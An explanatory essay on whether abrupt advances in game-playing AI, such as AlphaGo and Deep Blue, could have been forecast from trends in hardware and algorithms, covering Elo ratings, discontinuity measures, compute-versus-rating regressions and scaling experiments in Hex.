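# Can sudden jumps in game-playing AI be forecast from steady trends in hardware and algorithms?

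## How is playing strength measured, and what counts as a sudden jump?

Computer programs have played chess since the 1950s and Go for several decades. For most of that time, they improved at a fairly even pace as machines got faster and programmers found better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that chess programs gained around fifty rating points a year over four decades. She estimated a gain of about one amateur rank a year over three decades in Go, an East Asian game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory.

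In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won all five games against Fan Hui, the European Go champion. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board before. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, described the feat as one "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Five months after the Fan Hui games, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

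Inputs and results had both grown steadily, yet a landmark arrived years before many experts expected it. The trend may have broken, or people may have misread steady progress. Telling which happened requires a measure of playing strength and a definition of a jump, and both involve more choices than one might think.

### How a program picks its moves

Each legal move in a board game leads to a new position with its own legal moves, so the possible games form a tree. Tree search means looking ahead through these moves and replies. If a game offers about b moves per turn and lasts d turns, the tree has about b^d paths. Silver and colleagues give b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, or roughly 10^123 and 10^360 paths.

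No computer can follow either tree to the end, so a program stops somewhere and estimates which side stands better. This estimate is called its position evaluation. Traditional chess programs mostly count material, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. They value a pawn at 100, a knight or bishop at 300 to 350, a rook at about 500 and a queen at 850 to 1,000, with corrections for such things as an exposed king. A faster machine can apply the same evaluation to positions further ahead.

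Go has no such easy count because every stone is alike. Monte Carlo methods instead evaluate a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the finish and averaging the results. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs relied on from 2006, also uses the results to choose what to explore next, giving more samples to moves that have done well so far. AlphaGo added neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples. One network learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, which narrowed the search to a few candidates. Another learned to estimate the winner directly from the board, so the search could stop earlier.

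A program can get stronger through hardware progress (more or faster computation) or algorithmic progress (better methods on the same hardware). Grace estimated the algorithmic part by subtracting what faster machines had probably contributed from the total improvement. From noisy data, she estimated that each contributed roughly half of the improvement in both chess and Go.

Effort, meaning the people, money and data that go into one project, is a separate matter. Grace found in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, and the main version of the program that ran across several machines used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Those chips gave AlphaGo more computation, but nobody could have used a chart of hardware prices to predict DeepMind's decision to buy or borrow them.

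### Elo ratings

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for American chess and which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1971. A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 242 points gives 80%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so doubling the lead from 400 to 800 raises the expected score only from 91% to 99%. After each event, players gain rating points if they did better than the formula predicted and lose them if they did worse. Regan puts a master at 2200, the grandmaster title at 2500, and world champion Magnus Carlsen's 2014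 peak at 2882.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no predictions. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who play each other. Regan notes that even the ratings of the World Chess Federation and of national federations have drifted apart. The problem is worse for programs, because they mostly play other programs, and those games don't link their ratings to human ones. By Regan's count, all the notable contests between humans and computers under tournament conditions over forty years come to a few hundred games. Programs' ratings can also change for reasons other than how well they play. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one rating list dropped by around 200 points together. Grace inferred that the list's keepers had changed their methods, since the 2011 software was still available.

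The formula also assumes that strength is transitive. If A should score 64% against B, and B 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should score 76% against it, even if they have never played each other. The rules of a game don't guarantee this. A could score 64% against B, B 64% against C, and C 64% against A. All three would then end up with the same rating, and the formula would wrongly predict a score of 50% for every pairing.

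Elo gains can also mislead when programs play only their relatives. Developers often test a new version against the old one, or a program with more thinking time against a copy with less, and convert the score into Elo points. Regan quotes a 1990 paper by Hans Berliner and colleagues, who ran many such experiments in chess and warned that projections of this kind had repeatedly overestimated the real gain. One likely reason is that two versions share most of their weaknesses, so the stronger one wins by exploiting the few errors it no longer makes. Silver and colleagues computed the learning curve of AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, from games between its own successive versions. The curve is good evidence that the program kept improving, but it is less certain how many of those points would carry over to unrelated opponents.

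Rating gaps are also hard to estimate precisely from lopsided results. A program that wins 99 games out of 100 gets a lead of 798 points, and one that wins 98 gets 676, so a single game changes the estimate by more than 120 points.

### Ranks and stones

Go players have an older system that handles lopsided contests better. Amateur ranks start at around 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu, and then count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale with smaller steps. The weaker player may get handicap stones, which are free moves at the start, and among amateurs one stone makes up for about one rank. An amateur who needs four stones to have an equal chance of winning is about four ranks weaker, and players can measure this gap even when the weaker one would lose almost every game without a handicap. When testing AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues gave its opponents four stones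 in some games to make them harder for AlphaGo.

They also give a conversion for the online server KGS, where a gap of 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning, corresponds roughly to one amateur dan rank. If that held all along the scale (it may well not hold among beginners), Grace's stone a year would come to about 230 Elo a year, more than four times the pace of chess. Elo points describe results between players of one game, and a small advantage in skill decides the result more often in some games than in others, so the faster rise doesn't show that Go programming was going four times as well. At these rates, a gain of 250 points was about five years' work in chess and about one year's work in Go, which is a good reason to measure jumps in years rather than points.

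### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts, a research group that has collected historical cases of abrupt technological progress, defines a discontinuity in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity in years by dividing the gain since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed.

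Suppose chess programs have been gaining 50 rating points a year, and this year's best is 250 points above last year's. That is five years of progress in one year, so the new program is four years ahead of trend. AI Impacts would not report this jump, because its threshold is ten years ahead of trend for a substantial discontinuity and a hundred for a large one. To reach the ten-year threshold, the new program would have to gain 550 points in one year, and it should then score about 96% against last year's best.

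Because the method subtracts elapsed time, it counts no discontinuity if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once. It also leaves out measures that start from zero, since the first scooter is infinitely many years ahead of the trend in scooters.

Choosing the trend takes judgement. The researchers take the average rate between two points, decide by eye whether the curve is linear or exponential and where it begins, and start a new, faster trend only after two quick advances in a row. Some records are so sparse or irregular that a new point will land off any line drawn through them, so the researchers reserve the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

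In chess, the apparent size of a jump depends partly on how the ratings were collected. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and one notable jump of four years' progress, in 2008. Grace's earlier analysis of that jump found that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the Swedish testers moved to faster computers. The move raised the average program's rating by 120 points, or more than two years' progress at the trend of 50 points a year. A good part of the largest jump in three decades of computer chess may therefore be several years of ordinary hardware progress that the list recorded all at once. Rybka itself also seems to have contributed, since rating lists that had not changed their machines jumped too.

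### How the scale decides what looks sudden

Suppose a program gains exactly 50 Elo points a year while the human champion's rating stays constant. The table follows from the formula, and its last column assumes independent games without draws.

| Years from equality | Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | −800 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| −8 | −400 | 9% | 0.7% |
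| −4 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +4 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| +8 | +400 | 91% | 99.3% |
| +16 | +800 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, but the score per game follows an S-shaped curve, taking sixteen years to go from 9% to 91%. The chance of winning a match makes the same climb in eight. Newspapers reduce this to a single date, the day the machine beat the champion. Somebody who followed only the matches would see the machine lose hopelessly for years, compete closely for a short period and then beat humans permanently, even though its rating rose at a steady pace throughout. Percentage scores on tests of general-purpose AI models also flatten near their floor and ceiling.

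Two reasonable dates for when computers overtook people at chess, 1997 and 2006, are nine years apart. IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, scoring 2 points out of 6, and beat him in 1997 with 3.5. Under the Elo formula, those scores imply a gain of nearly 180 points in a year. Regan instead estimated the machine's strength from the quality of its moves, and got 2915 for 1996 and 2850 for 1997, each with a margin of about 200 points either way. His estimates show no sign of a leap, and six games could hardly have established one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that the 1997 win did not show Deep Blue to be the higher-rated player, and it dates the top machine rating passing the top human rating to 2006.

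One can also question the linear trend in chess ratings. In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten posted a graph of these ratings on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argued that computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while Elo, "the natural measure of chess-playing skill", had risen only linearly. He took this as a reason to doubt that self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, since designing better machines might show the same diminishing returns.

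Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. He accepted the mathematics in a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Exponentiating every rating gives a scale he called ExpElo, which makes the same predictions as Elo but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. If the rescaled rating is 10^(Elo/400), then gaining 50 Elo points a year means growth of 33% a year, and gaining 1,600 points over 32 years means a ten-thousandfold improvement. Felten still preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US federation sorts its players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide.

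That defence seems rather weak support for a conclusion about machine intelligence. Even spacing shows that players find the scale convenient, but hardly that each step is an equal amount of anything. One commenter, Sami Liedes, said that we can only order players from weaker to stronger, so any number attached to that ordering is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. A reader on the forum of Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* objected that human rating scales are plainly not linear in the number of people who reach each level.

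Felten made a better argument about the ceiling, which no rescaling can remove. A player who errs on one move in a hundred, in games of fifty moves, plays about half of all games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, that player should score at least half the points in those games, or 25% of the points overall, which corresponds to a rating no more than about 200 points below perfection. Felten cited Regan's estimate of around 3600 for perfect chess, when the best programs were rated about 3400 to 3500. He expected growth to level off within a few years on either scale.

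The same dispute has since arisen over general-purpose models. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a capability index that rises in a straight line with a measure of how long a task a model can complete, which curves upward. If task length were linear in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two successive Anthropic models, would be larger than all the progress before it.

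The choice of scale matters less for measuring the size of a jump, as long as the trend curve suits the scale. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year for ten years and then 250 in the eleventh. It has made five years of progress in one, which puts it four years ahead of the trend. On the exponential scale, it climbs from 1 to 17.8 in ten years and then leaps to 75. An exponential trend still puts it four years ahead, but a straight line through the first ten years rises by only 1.7 a year, which puts it 33 years ahead and well past the ten-year threshold. A claim that an advance was decades ahead of its time can therefore depend on the curve fitted to earlier progress. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases, which would avoid the mistake here.

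### Large, off trend, or unforeseen

People who call AlphaGo a surprise may mean that the advance was large, that it was off trend, or that nobody could have forecast it. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts likewise treats how common large discontinuities are and whether anything predicts them as separate questions.

A large advance can still be on trend. If the record has a ten-year gap and the next chess program is rated 500 points higher than the last, it is much stronger but exactly matches a trend of 50 points a year. Some off-trend advances are also easy to foresee. Anyone who knew that the Swedish testers were about to change computers could have predicted that their ratings would rise. Forecasts should be judged by what people could have known at the time, including plans and unpublished results that no rating chart contains.

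Even when progress is smooth, experts can disagree about where it will lead. In 1990 Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not bring a program to world championship level in the foreseeable future. The same year, the team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that deeper search would raise their machine's rating to 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. In Regan's judgement, Deep Blue's strength fell between the two projections.

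## How much of the steady progress in chess came from faster machines?

Extrapolation has worked better in chess than in any other game, because programs gained rating points at a fairly steady rate over most of the record. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that programs had gained about 40 Elo points a year since 1960. According to Grace, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a gain of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019.

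A trend like this is useful for forecasting only if its causes continue. Computer makers cut the price of computation at a predictable rate, but new programming ideas didn't arrive as predictably. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of those 40 or 50 points a year came from faster machines.

### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts puts the 2008 jump in the Swedish ratings at four years of progress. Another of its pages describes a jump in the same ratings as "a bit over five years of progress" and dates it to 2007. Both figures probably refer to the same rise. The smaller one subtracts the year that passed during the rise.

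At 50 points a year, five years of progress is about 250 points. The Swedish testers had replaced a 1.2 GHz computer with a 2.4 GHz one that had four processor cores, eight times the memory and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points from this change, which leaves about 130 for Deep Rybka 3. Grace found that the jumps were roughly 120 points smaller on CCRL and CEGT, the two lists that had kept their old machines, which fits this split. Rybka 3 therefore brought between two and three years of ordinary progress in one year, far below the ten-year threshold.

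Progress looks less steady on other rating lists than in the yearly Swedish figures. On CCRL, new versions of Rybka produced two visible jumps, in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes of leader between 2006 and 2013 are barely noticeable. Nobody could have predicted the date or size of those two jumps from processor speeds.

Grace looked for a burst in chess ratings from the spread of open-source engines and found none by 2013. A forecaster might have expected one. Robert Houdart, for example, who wrote the top-rated engine Houdini, said he owed much of its strength to ideas from two open engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT.

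### Tenfold computing power and 242 points

Thompson and colleagues measured the link between computing power and results in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For chess, they collected programs ranging from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 from 2019. They rated programs up to 2006 by their games against people, and later programs by their results in the World Computer Chess Championship. They measured computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second.

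They then fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 programs:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

Each tenfold increase in speed is associated with 242 more rating points, and each doubling with 73. The fitted line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings between programs, and its estimates are typically off by about 180 points.

Each extra level of a chess program's tree search multiplies the work by the same factor. If each level also adds a similar number of rating points, ratings rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling of computing power adds a similar number of points.

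The computing power in the chess record grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 powers of ten, a tenfold increase about every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 34 points a year, out of a total gain of 37.6 points a year. Faster machines therefore appear to have produced about nine tenths of the progress.

For Go, the researchers inferred ratings from the human opponents' ranks and the handicaps, and measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second. Across 104 programs since 1990, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 246 Elo points higher, almost the same as in chess. But the fitted line accounts for only 49% of the variation in ratings and typically misses by nearly 400 points. An Elo point also doesn't represent the same amount of skill in the two games, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

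Computing power and chess strength rose together, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Thompson and colleagues respond that engineers' experiments in these fields show that more computation improves results, and that owners would hardly have paid for ever larger machines otherwise. Both points are good evidence that speed helps, but neither shows that a tenfold speed-up by itself is worth 242 points. Thompson and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion than in their headline numbers, since there they count "the algorithm changes needed to harness it" as part of computing power.

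### Why the line can't separate machines from methods

Later programs ran on faster machines, and they also used better methods. Suppose a tenfold speed-up adds a points, better methods add s points a year on any machine, and computing power grows by g powers of ten a year. After t years the rating has risen by (a × g + s) × t, and the logarithm of computing power has risen by g × t. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope that the regression finds:

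slope = a + s/g.

The slope therefore includes the algorithmic progress. With g = 0.14, three quite different histories of chess give the same line:

| True effect of tenfold speed | Gain from better methods | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 242 points | none | 242 |
| 121 points | 17 points a year | 242 |
| none | 34 points a year | 242 |

The fit would be equally tight in all three cases, so we can't tell from the 88% which one happened. To find out, we would need programs that were unusually fast or slow for their date, or a regression that includes the date as a second variable. Thompson and colleagues removed the trend over time from their oil data, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, but they made no such correction in their main chess regression.

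David Levy and Monroe Newborn had made a similar inference in a 1991 book. They observed that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra level of search that faster machines allowed. Grace objected that this would mean almost no software progress in eleven years, which she found implausible.

In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues run a stricter test that compares changes from one observation to the next instead of levels, which removes any shared upward drift. The estimate for chess then falls from 242 points to 93, and computing power explains only 3% of the variation. For Go, the estimate falls only slightly, to 209, and the explained share falls to 24%. Thompson and colleagues point out that this method assumes that faster machines help at once, though programmers may need time to make use of them. The chess version is also extremely noisy, with a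 typical miss of nearly 1,800 points, so the figure of 93 is not very reliable. Still, the test suggests that much of the close fit in chess comes from computing power and playing strength both rising over time.

### Changing one thing at a time

Keeping the program fixed and changing its speed can isolate the effect of faster machines. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other at different search depths. According to Grace, he found that each extra level of search added about 200 rating points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Levy and Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed.

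The Swedish testers unintentionally ran the same kind of experiment when they changed machines in 2008. The new computer had twice the clock speed and four times the cores, which in theory gave it eight times the processing power. The average program gained 120 points, and Grace attributed around 30 of them to the 64-bit operating system.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested a modern engine on simulated old machines. He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines without a neural network, and played 10,000 matches between it, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older engines. He matched the speeds to computers of different years. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware, and it reached Garry Kasparov's 2850 on a simulated Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke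 estimates that better methods improved play as much as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power would have, or about ten years of hardware progress. He allows for errors of up to two years in the dates, and he gave the simulated old machines the same memory throughout, which may overstate their strength.

Phones offer a less controlled comparison. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, Pocket Fritz 4 reached grandmaster level in 2009 on a 528 MHz mobile phone. Twenty years after Deep Blue, an ordinary eight-core processor still examined only about a tenth as many positions per second as Deep Blue had, even though programs had long since become stronger than Deep Blue.

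Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the reverse experiment by giving an old engine a modern machine. He first tried Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't measure how much worse Rebel was. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Between those years, a good desktop processor had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Version 3 needed 32 times the computation to play as well as version 13, and eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. All of these were very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

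Hippke compared the 189 points gained from hardware with the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other. He attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and 50 to 70% to algorithms. These figures seem to overstate hardware's share. CCRL rates engines at equivalent speeds, so its 379-point gap excludes any gain from faster machines. Adding the hardware gain gives a total of 568 points, a third of it from hardware. Counting in doublings gives a similar share, since the new processors were worth three doublings and the new software five.

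The next table converts these results to points per tenfold speed.

| Evidence | Elo points per tenfold speed |
|---|---|
| Belle at different depths, ratings of 1400 to 2000 | about 257 |
| Swedish change of machines, 2008 | about 100 to 133 |
| Stockfish 8 slowed from 3400 to 2850 | about 170 |
| Stockfish 3 with eight times the computation | about 210 |
| Thompson and colleagues, main regression | 242 |
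| Thompson and colleagues, regression on changes | 93 |

The Swedish figure may be too low, because programs rarely get the full benefit of extra cores. The figure for Stockfish 3 is probably too high for normal games, because extra time helps most when programs have very little. In a discussion under Christiano (2021), *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke gave approximate gains per doubling of about 300 points at very low computing power, 70 in the middle and 30 after some ten doublings. Any single figure for the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power is therefore an average, since the gains shrink as computing power grows.

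If each tenfold increase in computing power really added between 100 and 200 points over the whole record, then with computing power growing by 0.14 powers of ten a year, faster machines would account for 14 to 28 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or 37% to 74%. Grace's rough estimate of 50% falls within this range, but the regression's 90% is above it. Poor data explains only part of the range's width.

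Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the other reason in his post, which offered prizes for experiments of this kind. He separates better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. One test, which measures the first of these, is how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on its original hardware. Another is how much computing power the old engine would need to beat the new one running on a modern machine. In his made-up example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software progress is a factor of 100 by the first test and 10,000 by the second. The second number is larger because it includes adaptation. Programmers in the 1990s had no reason to write for machines that didn't exist, so their methods gain little from the extra speed.

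If hardware and software multiply each other's value like this, neither accounts for an exact percentage of the progress. A forecaster can still use the combined trend if both keep growing as before, but predicting what would happen if one stopped growing is much harder.

One of Christiano's readers doubted that chess is typical. He argued that people choose chess for such studies because its record of progress is long and steady, so its steadiness is partly a selection effect. Problems solved by a single breakthrough have no long record to study.

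### Forecasting the champion's defeat

The best-known early forecast was not based on a trend. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. At the time, Bernstein's program had only just become able to play a complete game. Thompson and colleagues record that the program MacHack entered its first tournament ten years after the prediction and scored one draw and four losses against an amateur.

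By 1990 there were ratings to extrapolate. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did so that year and correctly expected a computer to beat the best human players by 2000. Two projections that Murray Campbell co-wrote in the same year also rested on measurements, but both missed. The optimistic one was about 550 rating points above Regan's estimate for the Deep Blue of 1997. The pessimistic one could be read as a reason to expect a long wait, but the wait was only seven years. Deep Blue didn't strictly refute that projection, which was about search with no added chess knowledge.

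A simple extrapolation would have predicted roughly when chess programs reached world champion level. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at a rating of about 2000. If a world champion is rated 2700 to 2850 and programs gain 40 to 50 points a year, they reach that level between 1994 and 2001. Forecasters in 1980 didn't have all the data behind these rates, which come partly from later years. In 1994, Coles published a rate of 40 points a year. Using that rate and Kasparov's rating of 2850, a reader would have predicted 2001, four years after Deep Blue actually beat Kasparov but still a very good forecast by the standards of the field.

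The Deep Blue team worked with a relation between speed and strength instead of a trend over time. When they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov, they expected 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists the speeds of Deep Blue and its forerunners:

| Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 50,000 |
| 1987 | 500,000 |
| 1988 | 720,000 |
| 1989 | 2 million |
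| 1991 | 7 million |
| 1996 | 100 million |
| 1997 | 200 million |

The rule implies a gain of 400 points from 1989 to 1997, but only 60 from the doubling in speed between the two Kasparov matches. Those matches can't confirm or refute the rule, because estimates of how Deep Blue's strength changed between them vary too widely. The rule was still useful for planning, since the machine became fast enough and won. It also agrees reasonably well with the controlled tests, most of which showed somewhat smaller gains or about the same.

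The regression line from 2022 would have produced a more optimistic forecast. At 200 million positions per second it gives a rating of 3087, about 240 points above Regan's estimate for Deep Blue. It reaches Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 21 million positions per second, a speed that IBM's machines passed between 1991 and 1996.

A rule of this kind gives the speed a machine needs, but not when anyone will build it. The speeds in the table doubled about once a year for twelve years, which took custom chips and IBM's money. The Coding Horror blogger's new desktop computer, with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor, examined 4.45 million positions per second. By that measure, he put the fastest desktops more than fifteen years behind Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware behind chess programs peaked at the time of the Kasparov matches and has fallen since.

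Deep Blue won nine years before programs on ordinary machines overtook the best human's rating, and much of that gap was therefore due to IBM's extra effort. Forecasters who extrapolated ratings from home computers predicted the progress about right, but they would still have missed the date of Deep Blue's win unless they knew how much IBM was willing to spend.

### Neural networks and the ratings of 2026

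Until the late 2010s, programmers wrote the evaluation formulas of the strongest engines by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. It put more of its computation into judging each position and less into searching deeply. Leela Chess Zero also uses this kind of network. Stockfish kept its deep tree search, but since version 12, released in 2020, it has used a neural network for evaluation by default.

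Thompson and colleagues measured chess computing power in positions per second. By that measure, an engine that does much more arithmetic on each position appears to use a slow computer when it may be using a very powerful one. This makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from faster machines.

The measure also leaves out training compute, which is used to build a system before it plays, and counts only test-time compute, which the system uses to choose its moves. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had obtained with large computers, because counting it as software progress would overstate the returns to human research. A network that learned from millions of games contains this kind of knowledge.

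One of his readers went further and argued that neural engines became strong mainly because new hardware made networks practical, while the underlying methods were old. That probably gives the programmers too little credit, but some evidence suggests that neural engines did depend on hardware. Hippke found that Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a 1990s processor, and that Stockfish 8 needed only about half the computation to play at that level. Some old machines may not be able to run the larger networks at all. Even very clever inventors could not have made a method like this succeed much earlier.

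It is less clear that neural evaluation produced a jump. AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with one system, but had not investigated it. In chess alone, the ratings show little sign of a jump. At the start of 2018 the best programs were rated about 3400 to 3500. At the end of 2022 Leela led the Swedish list with 3575, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022). That is a gain of 75 to 175 points in five years, when the old trend would have added 250. The two figures may come from different lists, so the comparison is rough.

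In the Swedish testers' ratings, Stockfish 15 was one point behind Leela, 17 points ahead of Stockfish 14 and level with Stockfish 13, so two new releases had produced no measurable net gain. This would be expected if Regan's estimate of around 3600 for perfect play is roughly right, because engines that almost never lose can improve a good deal without gaining many points.

Other lists give higher ratings. In 2026 Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a site that tests engines, set Stockfish 19 at 3905 and measured newer versions against it. Pohl chose that number as a fixed point, so its difference from the Swedish 3574 doesn't measure four years of progress. He also warns against comparing engine ratings with human ones. Subtracting Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 would give a lead of 1,023 points and an expected score for Carlsen of about 0.3%, but Pohl argues that realistic Elo numbers for engines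 no longer exist because they are so far beyond people. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo. Each of his tests takes 3,000 games and five days. One measured a 4-point difference from a week of changes to Stockfish, which is close to the smallest difference that 3,000 games can detect.

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, its twelfth title in a row, by beating a newer engine, Reckless, in a 100-game final. The qualifying division was much closer than the final, with 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for Reckless and 31 for Leela. These results rank the engines against each other but not against human players. Anyone who extended the old trend of 50 points a year to 2026 would have no rating list to check the result against.

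## Does a single method improve smoothly as it gets more computing power?

Chess programmers changed their methods while their machines got faster, so the historical record can't show what computing power does by itself. Researchers can isolate its effect by training the same learning method from scratch many times, with a different amount of computation each time. For board games, they have mostly done this with AlphaZero's method, which needs no examples of human play and very few changes from one game to the next.

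### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and gives two outputs. One is a probability p for each legal move. The other is an estimate v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The network starts with random numbers inside it, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses p to choose the moves to explore and v to evaluate the positions it reaches.
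2. The program turns the number of times the search visited each move into new move probabilities π and uses them to pick its move. If it has visited three moves 60, 30 and 10 times, π is 60%, 30% and 10%.
3. After the game, it stores every position together with π and the final result z.
4. It adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

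Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the quantity that step 4 reduces:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner. The second, a sum over the legal moves a, is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large.

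The loop works because a network plays better with search than without it. Training the network on the moves the search chooses can therefore improve it, and the next search then starts from better guesses.

Most of the training compute goes into playing the games. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a family of chess networks, reports that each position in a training game typically takes hundreds of network evaluations. Neumann and Gros counted around 2,000 evaluations during play for every one used to update the network. An experimenter can raise the training compute by using a larger network, which needs more computation per evaluation, or by running the training loop longer.

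### Two hundred Hex players

Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes the most informative experiment of this kind, which used Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because the board can be any size and the rules are simple enough to run very fast on graphics processors.

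Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having each play 1,024 games against every other snapshot for its board, about 700 million games in all. Jones also included MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set its rating to zero, so all weaker players have negative ratings. Jones therefore knew the exact rating of perfect play, which people can only estimate in chess. The best models played level with MoHex.

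Each training run started at random play, climbed and then levelled off, at a rating that depended on the network. Jones took the best rating that any model had reached for each amount of training compute, and fitted a curve made of three straight pieces to these best results:

floor = 570 − 270b

incline = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430b − 4,400

Elo = incline, but never below the floor or above 0.

Here b is the width of the board and C is the training compute, counted in single arithmetic operations. A model's rating stays at the floor, the level of random play, until the model has enough compute. It then climbs an incline of about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reaches perfect play. On the incline, a player with twice its opponent's training compute should score about 71%, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

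The table follows from the fitted formula.

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute where the rise begins (trillion operations) | Compute for perfect play (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 4×4 | −510 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 0.9 | 340 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7 | 16,000 |

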